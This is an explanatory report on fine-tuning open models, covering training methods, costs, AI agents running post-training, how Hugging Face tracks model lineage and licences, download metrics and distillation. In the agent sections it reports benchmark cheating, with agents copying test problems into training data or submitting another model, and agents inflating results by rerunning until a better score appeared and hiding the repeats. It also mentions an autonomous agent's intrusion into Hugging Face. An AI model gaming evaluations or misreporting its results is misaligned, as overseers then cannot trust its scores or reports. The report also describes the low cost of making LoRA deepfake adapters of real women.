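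Preference training uses comparisons. A physician reads two summaries of the same note and marks the better one. Until 2023 the usual way to use such judgements was to train a second model to predict them, and then to reward the first model for answers that the second one scored highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published that year, removes the second model. For a note x with a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected summary y⁻, it minimises

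−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a summary, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how far the model can drift from its starting point. At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the error is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the error falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. When the hospital trains an adapter, the starting model needs no extra memory, because the program can get π₀ by switching the adapter off.

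Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Summaries are hard to check automatically, but a hospital might also want the model to read tumour stages out of letters, and a script could compare each stage with the entry in the cancer registry. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, has the model write several answers to the same letter. The script gives each answer a reward r, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group:

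Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the model answers eight times and gets the stage right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. PPO, an older method, uses another neural network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

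If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that letter. A run can continue for hours in this state. Hugging Face plans to have TRL detect this and suggest a change to the reward.

GRPO is also slower than the other two methods because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. The standard version alternates between generating and training. Dirhoussi describes a version for adapters that does both at the same time on separate rented machines. After an update, the training machine has to send the new weights to the machines that generate the answers. A rank-1 adapter is only a few megabytes, so the machines can transfer it through ordinary online storage instead of a specialised network.

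### What the training run costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to calculate the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. For eight billion parameters and ten million tokens, that makes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Ten million tokens would cover the Erlangen department's 14,479 letters once, at about 700 tokens each. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre card introduced in 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A well-run job might use 40% of that:

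4.8 × 10¹⁷ / (0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3,850 seconds

or a little over an hour. LoRA would save almost a third of the operations.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) budgets $2.50 to $3 an hour for the newer H100. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 on paper, so it would finish the run in about 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Even if an A100 cost as much per hour as an H100, the run would cost little more than $3. Real jobs often take far longer because they pass through the data several times or use slower cards. But renting an H100 for all 58 hours of the Erlangen run would still have cost less than $175, so Unsloth's speed-up mainly saves the hospital time rather than money.

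Reinforcement learning costs more for the same size of model. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news item, describes a Hugging Face recipe that trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a toy problem. Four copies of the model each hold a number between 1 and 99, exchange messages, and must submit all four numbers in order. Over 75 updates, the teams' success rate rose from 7% to 82%. The run takes about five hours on two H200 cards, which are H100s with more memory, and costs about $50. OpenRSI, a project that sets model-building tasks for AI agents, lists a much larger reinforcement learning run on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model.

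| Job | GPU time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 8 billion parameters, ten million tokens | 20 minutes on one H100 | about $1 |
| The same model for as long as the Erlangen run | 58 hours on one H100 | $145 to $174 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.6 billion parameters, toy problem | 5 hours on two H200s | about $50 |
| Reinforcement learning, 122 billion parameters, five subject areas | 20,864 H100-hours | $52,000 to $63,000 |

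The low prices therefore apply to adapting a finished model to a narrow job. Turning a newly pretrained model into an all-round assistant takes more, and Lambert argues that doing so at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for people without large resources, much as pre-training did by early 2023. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from an open project with non-profit funding, whose developers published their code and data. Snowball roughly matched the quality of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which put it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

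### Costs that the libraries leave in place

The training data can cost more than the computing. The Erlangen department already had an archive of letters written by its physicians. A hospital without one might ask its doctors to write 1,000 example summaries, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. Data for reinforcement learning is even scarcer. Feuer found very little high-quality public data, and writes that other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers. He also considers the open reinforcement learning software immature compared with what the leading laboratories use.

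Somebody then has to check whether the model works. TRL logs the training error, but a low error would not have revealed the false statements in the Erlangen model's letters, which physicians had to find. Hugging Face concedes that training is "still too often driven by vibes", with people convincing themselves that a run is working because the error falls and a few samples look good.

Many fine-tuning runs fail. Rank and colleagues published the log of a session in which an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to write short programs. The first run used 203,000 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a second run, but the model would not load because a file was missing. Once that was fixed, the model solved 29% of the test problems, and a third run raised this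 to 37%. The whole session took 9 hours and 20 minutes, or about $28 of H100 time, most of which went to the first run, which produced no usable model.

Serving the model costs money for as long as it stays available. Renting an H100 around the clock costs $22,000 to $26,000 a year, thousands of times the calculated price of the training run. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a much cheaper card, and a hospital that buys one then pays mainly for electricity and staff. Even so, the hospital will probably spend more on serving the model than it did on training it.

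### Agents that run the fine-tune

Even with the libraries, the hospital also needs someone who can choose the settings and fix what breaks. AI coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, now do part of this work, and toolmakers have begun to support them. Axolotl includes documentation written for agents such as Claude Code, which they can open with a command, and Hugging Face wants TRL to issue its warnings in a form that software can act on.

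Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well AI agents carry out post-training from start to finish. They give an agent a base model, a test to improve its score on, ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no training data or starter code. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, which range from school arithmetic to health advice. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's original score.

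The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained for general use, scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 18.1% without further training.

Results varied widely between tests. Opus 4.6 raised the average on function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for other software) from 1.5% to 75.9%, but on competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5%. Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for many purposes, so a specialist had an advantage. The 89% is also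 less certain because the same agent trained on the test data for three of the four base models in that test. The cheating detector should have caught any such run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

The agents used the same tools as the imagined hospital. All of them used SFT as their main method, through TRL or the basic Transformers trainer, and only the Claude models tried GRPO. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually retrained all the weights. The agents spent most of their effort rewriting the data and adjusting settings.

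The agents cheated often enough to matter to anyone who has an agent do a fine-tune and trusts the reported score. In the later part of the study, Rank and colleagues counted 23 suspected violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 gave up on one task after repeated failures and submitted the developer's finished model. A hospital can guard against an agent copying test material into the training data by keeping its test notes where the agent cannot read them.

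Agents have improved since then. Sonnet 4.5, the best Claude model available to Rank and colleagues in September 2025, would have scored 9.9%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score six months later. By November 2026 researchers were running the benchmark with much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in *TrainExplorer* (2026). Other researchers have raised scores by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that organises the search for data and one that divides the job into fixed stages. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so a model can learn to do post-training without that added structure.

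In a pilot by the research organisation METR, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which gives a rough idea of how much a newer model helps with this kind of work.

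Agents do much worse when they have to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to develop a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at equal running time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

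Both models reported inflated results because they repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

Knowing about SDPO helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so Owen and Bye think that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming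 up with them.

Most people who adapt a downloaded model don't need a new method. The libraries already include a standard recipe, SFT with LoRA, and the agents in PostTrainBench could run it from start to finish for about $30 of compute.

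## How the model hub stores, labels and redistributes adapted models

Much of the sharing of fine-tuned models happens on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models. The company that runs it is also behind Transformers, PEFT and TRL. The site held more than 3 million public models in late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report.

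Two studies describe how adapted models move through the hub. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models from the labels on their pages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to measure which models people download.

### From download to upload and back

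The hub keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a version history. The repository's name combines the account and the model, as in Qwen/Qwen3-8B. The Transformers library uses this name to download the model once, then loads the saved copy from disk. After training, one command creates a repository under the user's account and uploads the result. Other people can then load the fine-tuned model by its new name and fine-tune it again.

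Suppose a hospital wants to share its summarising adapter, which it trained on notes without private details. It uploads the adapter's weights, a description page and a small settings file that records the rank, the matrices the adapter changes and the name of the base model. A second hospital gives the adapter's name to PEFT, which reads the settings file, downloads the base model and attaches the adapter. The second hospital can then use the adapter without having the first hospital's notes or repeating the training.

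Adapters are much smaller than full models, so they are quicker to share. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 84 MB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model. Over a 100-megabit connection, the adapter downloads in about seven seconds and the full model in more than twenty minutes. A hospital group with 100 adapters for different departments would need 8.4 GB of storage plus one copy of the base model, while 100 merged models would take up 1.6 TB. The difference is larger for GLM-5, where a rank-2 adapter on the experts would be about 1.9 GB and the full model is about 1.5 TB at 16 bits.

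Some people upload merged models because a merged model runs in programs that don't support adapters. It also keeps working if the base model is no longer on the hub, whereas an adapter would be useless to anyone without a saved copy of the base. Unlike an adapter, which has to name its base model to work, a merged model runs even if its maker never mentions where it came from.

### A file format that cannot run code

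Loading a stranger's model used to be as risky as running a stranger's program, because PyTorch, which most of these libraries are built on, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. So someone could hide a command in a model file that would run when another person loaded the weights.

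Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of every matrix, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. The loading program only copies these numbers into memory, so it doesn't execute any instructions from the file. It can also read only the matrices it needs, which speeds up loading when several GPUs each hold part of a model. Transformers now saves models in this format by default.

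Formats other than safetensors remain common. Longpre and colleagues could get parameter counts from the hub's safetensors data for only 23.6% of models, and they estimated most of the rest from file sizes.

The format protects the computer that loads the weights, but it can't show whether the weights contain an unwanted behaviour. It also doesn't cover the Python code that some repositories include for an unusual network design. Transformers will run that code if the user gives permission.

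### What a derivative inherits

The hub shows a model's ancestry in a base-model label, which lists the parent and the type of derivative (fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge). Training libraries often fill in the label automatically, but an uploader can delete or omit it. Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records often lacked this kind of information, so they hired people to look it up for the most popular models.

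The labels that do exist are enough to reconstruct large families. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants when they collected their data. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, but these extended the family to five generations. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model depends on four earlier rounds of choices by different people.

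Licences often change when models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that they differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of changes moved down the ranking. Random changes would have fitted any ranking only about half the time. The top eight licences all restrict use or commerce in some way, and include those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. MIT, Apache 2.0 and most other standard open licences ranked lower.

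The Gemma licence rules out certain uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms. Uploaders who replaced it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Someone who finds a Gemma derivative labelled Apache may never learn that Google set limits, even if those limits still apply. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action, but some uploaders may have chosen a familiar licence for their own contribution without checking the parent model's.

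Access conditions can also disappear when someone redistributes a model. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download a Llama model from its account. But each repository has its own access settings, so an uploader can publish a merged derivative that anyone can download without seeing those terms.

The model card, the page where developers describe a model's purpose, training, test results and known risks, also tends to get shorter when a model is adapted. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of all models, with a median length of about 240 words. Nearly every model in a family tree had one, but a parent's card was on average twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters.

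About 30% of derivatives had model cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merged or quantised models, so they probably come from the training libraries. The standard trainer in Transformers, for example, can write a card that gives the base model, the training settings and the error. It writes "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations, and many people upload the card without adding that information.

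Shared tools may also explain why fine-tunes of the same parent have similar labels. Laufer and colleagues compared the words in the models' labels and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Unrelated changes would have left each fine-tune closer to the parent, but people who fine-tune a model tend to change the same things. For instance, they shorten the list of languages and usually keep English.

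Information about training data is also becoming scarcer. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, those with public training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. The researchers judged derivatives only by the data used to adapt them, so a fine-tune whose maker published that data could count as transparent even if the original model's training data was secret.

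Neither study measured how often derivatives report safety tests. Laufer and colleagues analysed the length and wording of the cards, and none of the seven questions that Longpre and colleagues asked about each model concerned safety. The card that Transformers generates has no safety results unless the uploader adds them, which suggests that many fine-tunes report none. The base model's card can't substitute for these results, because any tests it describes took place before fine-tuning changed the weights.

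### Who repackages models for other people

Many of the most popular uploads come from people who did not train the model. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues obtained weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave the team access to records that outsiders can't see. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

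Trained annotators researched details that the hub doesn't record for the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most popular in at least one week. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads in this group, models whose makers had continued the pre-training of an existing model for another 16%, and quantised models for 4%. At least 7% of downloads went to models that had been adapted two or more times.

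These figures cover five years and understate the recent growth in compression. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, LoRA and similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, while merging fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

Demand for compressed models has created a group of intermediaries, who convert other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers or in particular programs. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, one intermediary received more downloads than any company that trains its own models:

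| Account | What it mainly publishes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | Conversions for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | DeepSeek's own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Image and video models repackaged for the program ComfyUI | 5.4% |
| Qwen | Alibaba's own Qwen models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Conversions for Apple computers | 2.6% |

The ranking depends on who is credited with each download. Here, a download of a converted Qwen model counts toward the account that converted it. In other calculations, Longpre and colleagues credited such downloads to the original developer.

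Conversions have multiplied since then. The most common format for home use is GGUF, which packs quantised weights and a tokenizer into one file for llama.cpp and similar programs. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, reports that GGUF repositories grew 464% over seven months, compared with 16% for repositories in the Transformers format. The hub held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published only 54.

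So most people who run Qwen in GGUF form probably depend on someone other than Alibaba for the file. If Alibaba corrects a fault, the correction reaches them only after an intermediary converts the new version and they download it.

Unsloth plays a similar role for fine-tuning. Besides software that speeds up training, it publishes quantised copies of well-known models that are ready to train. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the hub's third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. It gives Google 82,506 derivatives and Qwen 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000. If the report used the same measure for every organisation, between 58,000 and 82,500 models have an Unsloth copy listed as their base. The original developer is at least one step further back in the family tree of those models.

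Large companies also repackage models. Most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, compressed versions or conversions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that time, many of them adapted to run well on the companies' own hardware.

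Hugging Face's summer report describes a sustained intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous AI agent. The AI Wire reports it as the first known case of an agent doing this on its own initiative. Staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they finished it with a quantised (compressed) copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers.

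### Counting Qwen's descendants

Qwen is now by far the most popular base for new derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted the new fine-tunes and adapters that named one of them as a base. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. According to The AI Wire, the summer report attributes Qwen's success to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence.

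The total number of Qwen derivatives is harder to pin down, because published counts use different definitions:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivatives of the Qwen family | more than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | All models with a Qwen tag | more than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | Models built on Qwen | more than 170,000 |
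| Alibaba, August 2026 | Derivatives in Qwen's "ecosystem" | more than 300,000 |

Both March figures come from the spring report by Hugging Face (2026), and Alibaba gave its figure to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. The summer report gives a growth rate of 180 to 210 new repositories a day, which would raise the count from 151,448 to about 170,000 after three more months. Alibaba's figure is nearly twice as high, so it presumably includes models that Hugging Face leaves out or that people published elsewhere.

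Lambert and Brand use a stricter definition than any of these. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as GGUF files and other conversions for home use. Even so, they attribute a spike in Qwen's share in June 2024 mostly to spam. Their method would also miss a fine-tune that names an Unsloth copy as its base, unless that copy is on their list.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

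Most models on the hub are rarely downloaded. Of the 2.96 million public models in the summer report, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% received 99.2% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, ten accounted for 24.8% of the group's downloads.

Other published figures on concentration are less reliable. In the spring report, the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their 2,875 models, chosen by taking the top 200 of each week, so Hugging Face seems to have misread the study. The summer figures also conflict with the study. They imply that about 426,000 models have 200 or more downloads, but Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so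 the two sources must have counted differently.

The most downloaded models are mostly not chatbots. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of lifetime downloads among models of known size, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of the small models turn text into lists of numbers for search engines or sort images into categories. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model detected explicit images. Text generators accounted for only 17.6% of downloads in Friedman's sample.

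No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that summer, and 13 of the 25 had a creation date in 2022. Some of those 13 are probably older, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already on the site.

Automated traffic accounts for some of the downloads of small, old models. Programmers run automatic tests after every change to their software, and a test that needs a language model usually downloads a small one. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for serving models, whose tests regularly downloaded a 125-million-parameter Meta model that hardly anyone used for real work. To reduce this effect, they counted a download in many of their analyses only if the model was less than a year old.

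Raw download counts can be much higher than counts that exclude a user's repeat downloads on the same day. Users and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text-matching model, 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. That is about 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues found for all 851,000 models over five years, with those repeats excluded.

AI agents now add to the traffic, and their contribution varies widely. Claude Code made 67.8% of the agent requests to the hub in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. A change in how one agent fetches files could raise or lower a model's count even if the same number of people used the model.

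Download counts also leave out much of a model's use. The European hospital that runs Qwen3-235B for more than a thousand staff may have downloaded it only once. Cloud companies keep their own copies and serve them to many customers, and people in China can use other hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Once a copy is downloaded, Hugging Face can't see how often someone runs it, fine-tunes it or passes it on. A derivative with few downloads may have many users, and someone who wants to misuse it only needs to download it once.

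Lambert and Brand tried to make comparisons fairer by judging each model against others of its size. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in the same size group at the same age:

RAM = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days

A week after release, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.97 and OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 19.19. Qwen3.5-4B's score means it had 6.97 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size group had at that age, or roughly 167,000 compared with about 24,000. The metric corrects for small models' advantage in raw download counts, but it can't separate downloads by people from downloads by automated tests.

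OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to models at many companies, can measure how much text the models process, and its data sometimes differ greatly from download counts. Meta's Llama models had the second-highest total of downloads in March 2026, at 476 million, but their share of OpenRouter's traffic among leading open models had fallen to zero by August 2025. MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reached 27.2% of that traffic in January 2026, about a month after its release, without a comparable number of downloads. But OpenRouter's data have their own biases. Lambert and Brand had data only for its ten busiest open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a main source because its users favour models that they can't easily reach elsewhere.

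The different measures agree on the broad trend toward Chinese models. These models accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 and more than 70% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in January, and they had overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face. The data are much weaker evidence of how many people use any particular fine-tune.

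## Which capabilities fine-tuning spreads and what limits it

A fine-tuned model can outperform its base model for several reasons. Fine-tuning may draw out a skill the model learned in pre-training, teach it a narrow skill it lacked, or teach it to imitate a stronger model's answers, which developers call distillation. Most projects mix these effects, so the most useful experiments start from the same base model and change only the training.

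### Drawing out skills the base model has

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model reason well. The researchers collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning for each. They chose the 1,000 examples from this set for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 cards, which would cost about $20 at the rates used earlier for the Erlangen run.

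On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest with 30 questions, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when a program added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to end its reasoning, which made the model check its work.

A thousand solutions can't teach much mathematics, so the base model must already have known most of what it needed. Muennighoff and colleagues found further support for this when they trained on all 59,000 examples. The model scored 53.3%, only one more correct answer than with 1,000, and the run took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

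Li, Cao, Griggs and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what the model learns in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 17,000 long solutions and found that LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling the steps lowered it far more. Apparently, the model learned to break a problem up, check its work and backtrack, and relied on its pre-training for the mathematics.

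These scores are rough, because one question on AIME is worth more than three percentage points. Li and colleagues measured the same starting model at 16.7%, three questions lower than Muennighoff and colleagues did. That much noise can't explain the gains, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two methods.

### Teaching a narrow skill

*LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang, Abid and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of narrow fine-tuning, and it comes from Predibase, a company that sells fine-tuning. The researchers used 4-bit LoRA to train 310 adapters, one for each combination of ten small base models and 31 tasks. The tasks included classifying news stories, extracting names from text and turning questions into database queries. On average, the adapted models scored 34 points higher than their base models and 10 points higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which received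 the same tasks as prompts. GPT-4 scored higher on six of the 31 tasks, mostly broad ones such as writing Python programs and answering exam questions from many subjects.

Part of the 34-point gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, which also accounted for much of the gain in PostTrainBench. Still, a small model that beats GPT-4 at one task is useful to someone who needs only that task done.

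Fine-tuning adds new facts to a model less easily than new formats. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested which facts a Google model could already recall, then fine-tuned it on question sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it could recall before. A hospital that needs its model to give this year's drug prices would therefore do better to let it look them up.

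With enough data, however, fine-tuning can add a substantial new ability, and speakers of small languages have gained from it. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which could read some Icelandic but hardly write it. They trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text in six languages, then on about 58,000 sentences paired with their translations. Its score for translating English into Icelandic rose from about 1 to about 25 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Across ten translation directions, the resulting models did better on average than NLLB, a dedicated Meta translation system with 54 billion parameters.

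Fewer than 400,000 people live in Iceland, so a commercial laboratory has little reason to build a model for them. Teaching a model Icelandic cost more than drawing out reasoning did, but it was still cheap. The earlier training-cost formula gives roughly 620 H100-hours for the 20 billion tokens, or less than $2,000. BLEU scores don't measure whether Icelanders found the translations useful.

### Adapters that depict real people

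People also fine-tune image generators, and those who do so to cause harm most often add the ability to depict a particular person. An image model such as Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing woman in a kitchen, but it needs an adapter to draw a specific private individual, because her photographs were not in its training data or appeared too rarely.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched model descriptions on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a hub for image generation, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, and many descriptions indicated that the models were meant for making sexual imagery without consent. The targets ranged from international celebrities to Instagram users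 with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Many of these models were LoRA adapters, and Hawkins and colleagues report that training one requires about 20 photographs, a 24 GB graphics card and 15 minutes. The person depicted does not have to be famous, and the maker needs little skill. An adapter trained on a little-known person can do serious harm even if only one person uses it.

The figures measure supply better than harm. A download may lead to no images or thousands, and a search of public descriptions misses adapters that have vague names or are shared privately. The number of victims could therefore be well above the number identifiable from the two hubs.

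### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to predict them. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not its weights, so a closed model can be the teacher for an open one if the closed model's owner fails to notice or prevent the collection.

DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration with its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used only supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples it had gathered, roughly three-quarters of them worked reasoning problems. For comparison, the company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

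| Model | How its makers adapted it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's own post-training | 26.7% |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | More than 10,000 steps, no teacher | 47.0% |
| s1, also from Qwen 32B | 1,000 solutions written by Gemini | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 samples, mostly from R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

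The student came within about seven points of a teacher roughly twenty times its size. It also beat a model of its own size that had learned by trial and error, and DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper way to make a small model reason well. The student trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, which Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on a teacher's solutions, and scored about 23 points higher. This gives a rough idea of what the extra data added, although the teachers and the exact starting models differed.

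Student models copy some abilities much better than others. The smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that also require factual knowledge, it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had found a starker gap in open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident style, but tests of factual accuracy showed little or no improvement on subjects that the copied answers had not covered.

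In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign developers of unauthorised distillation and asserted that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The two claims are compatible because a student that only imitates its teacher should stay below it. If the developer then continues training the student with reinforcement learning, the teacher's performance is no longer the limit.

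### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base is disputed. The argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

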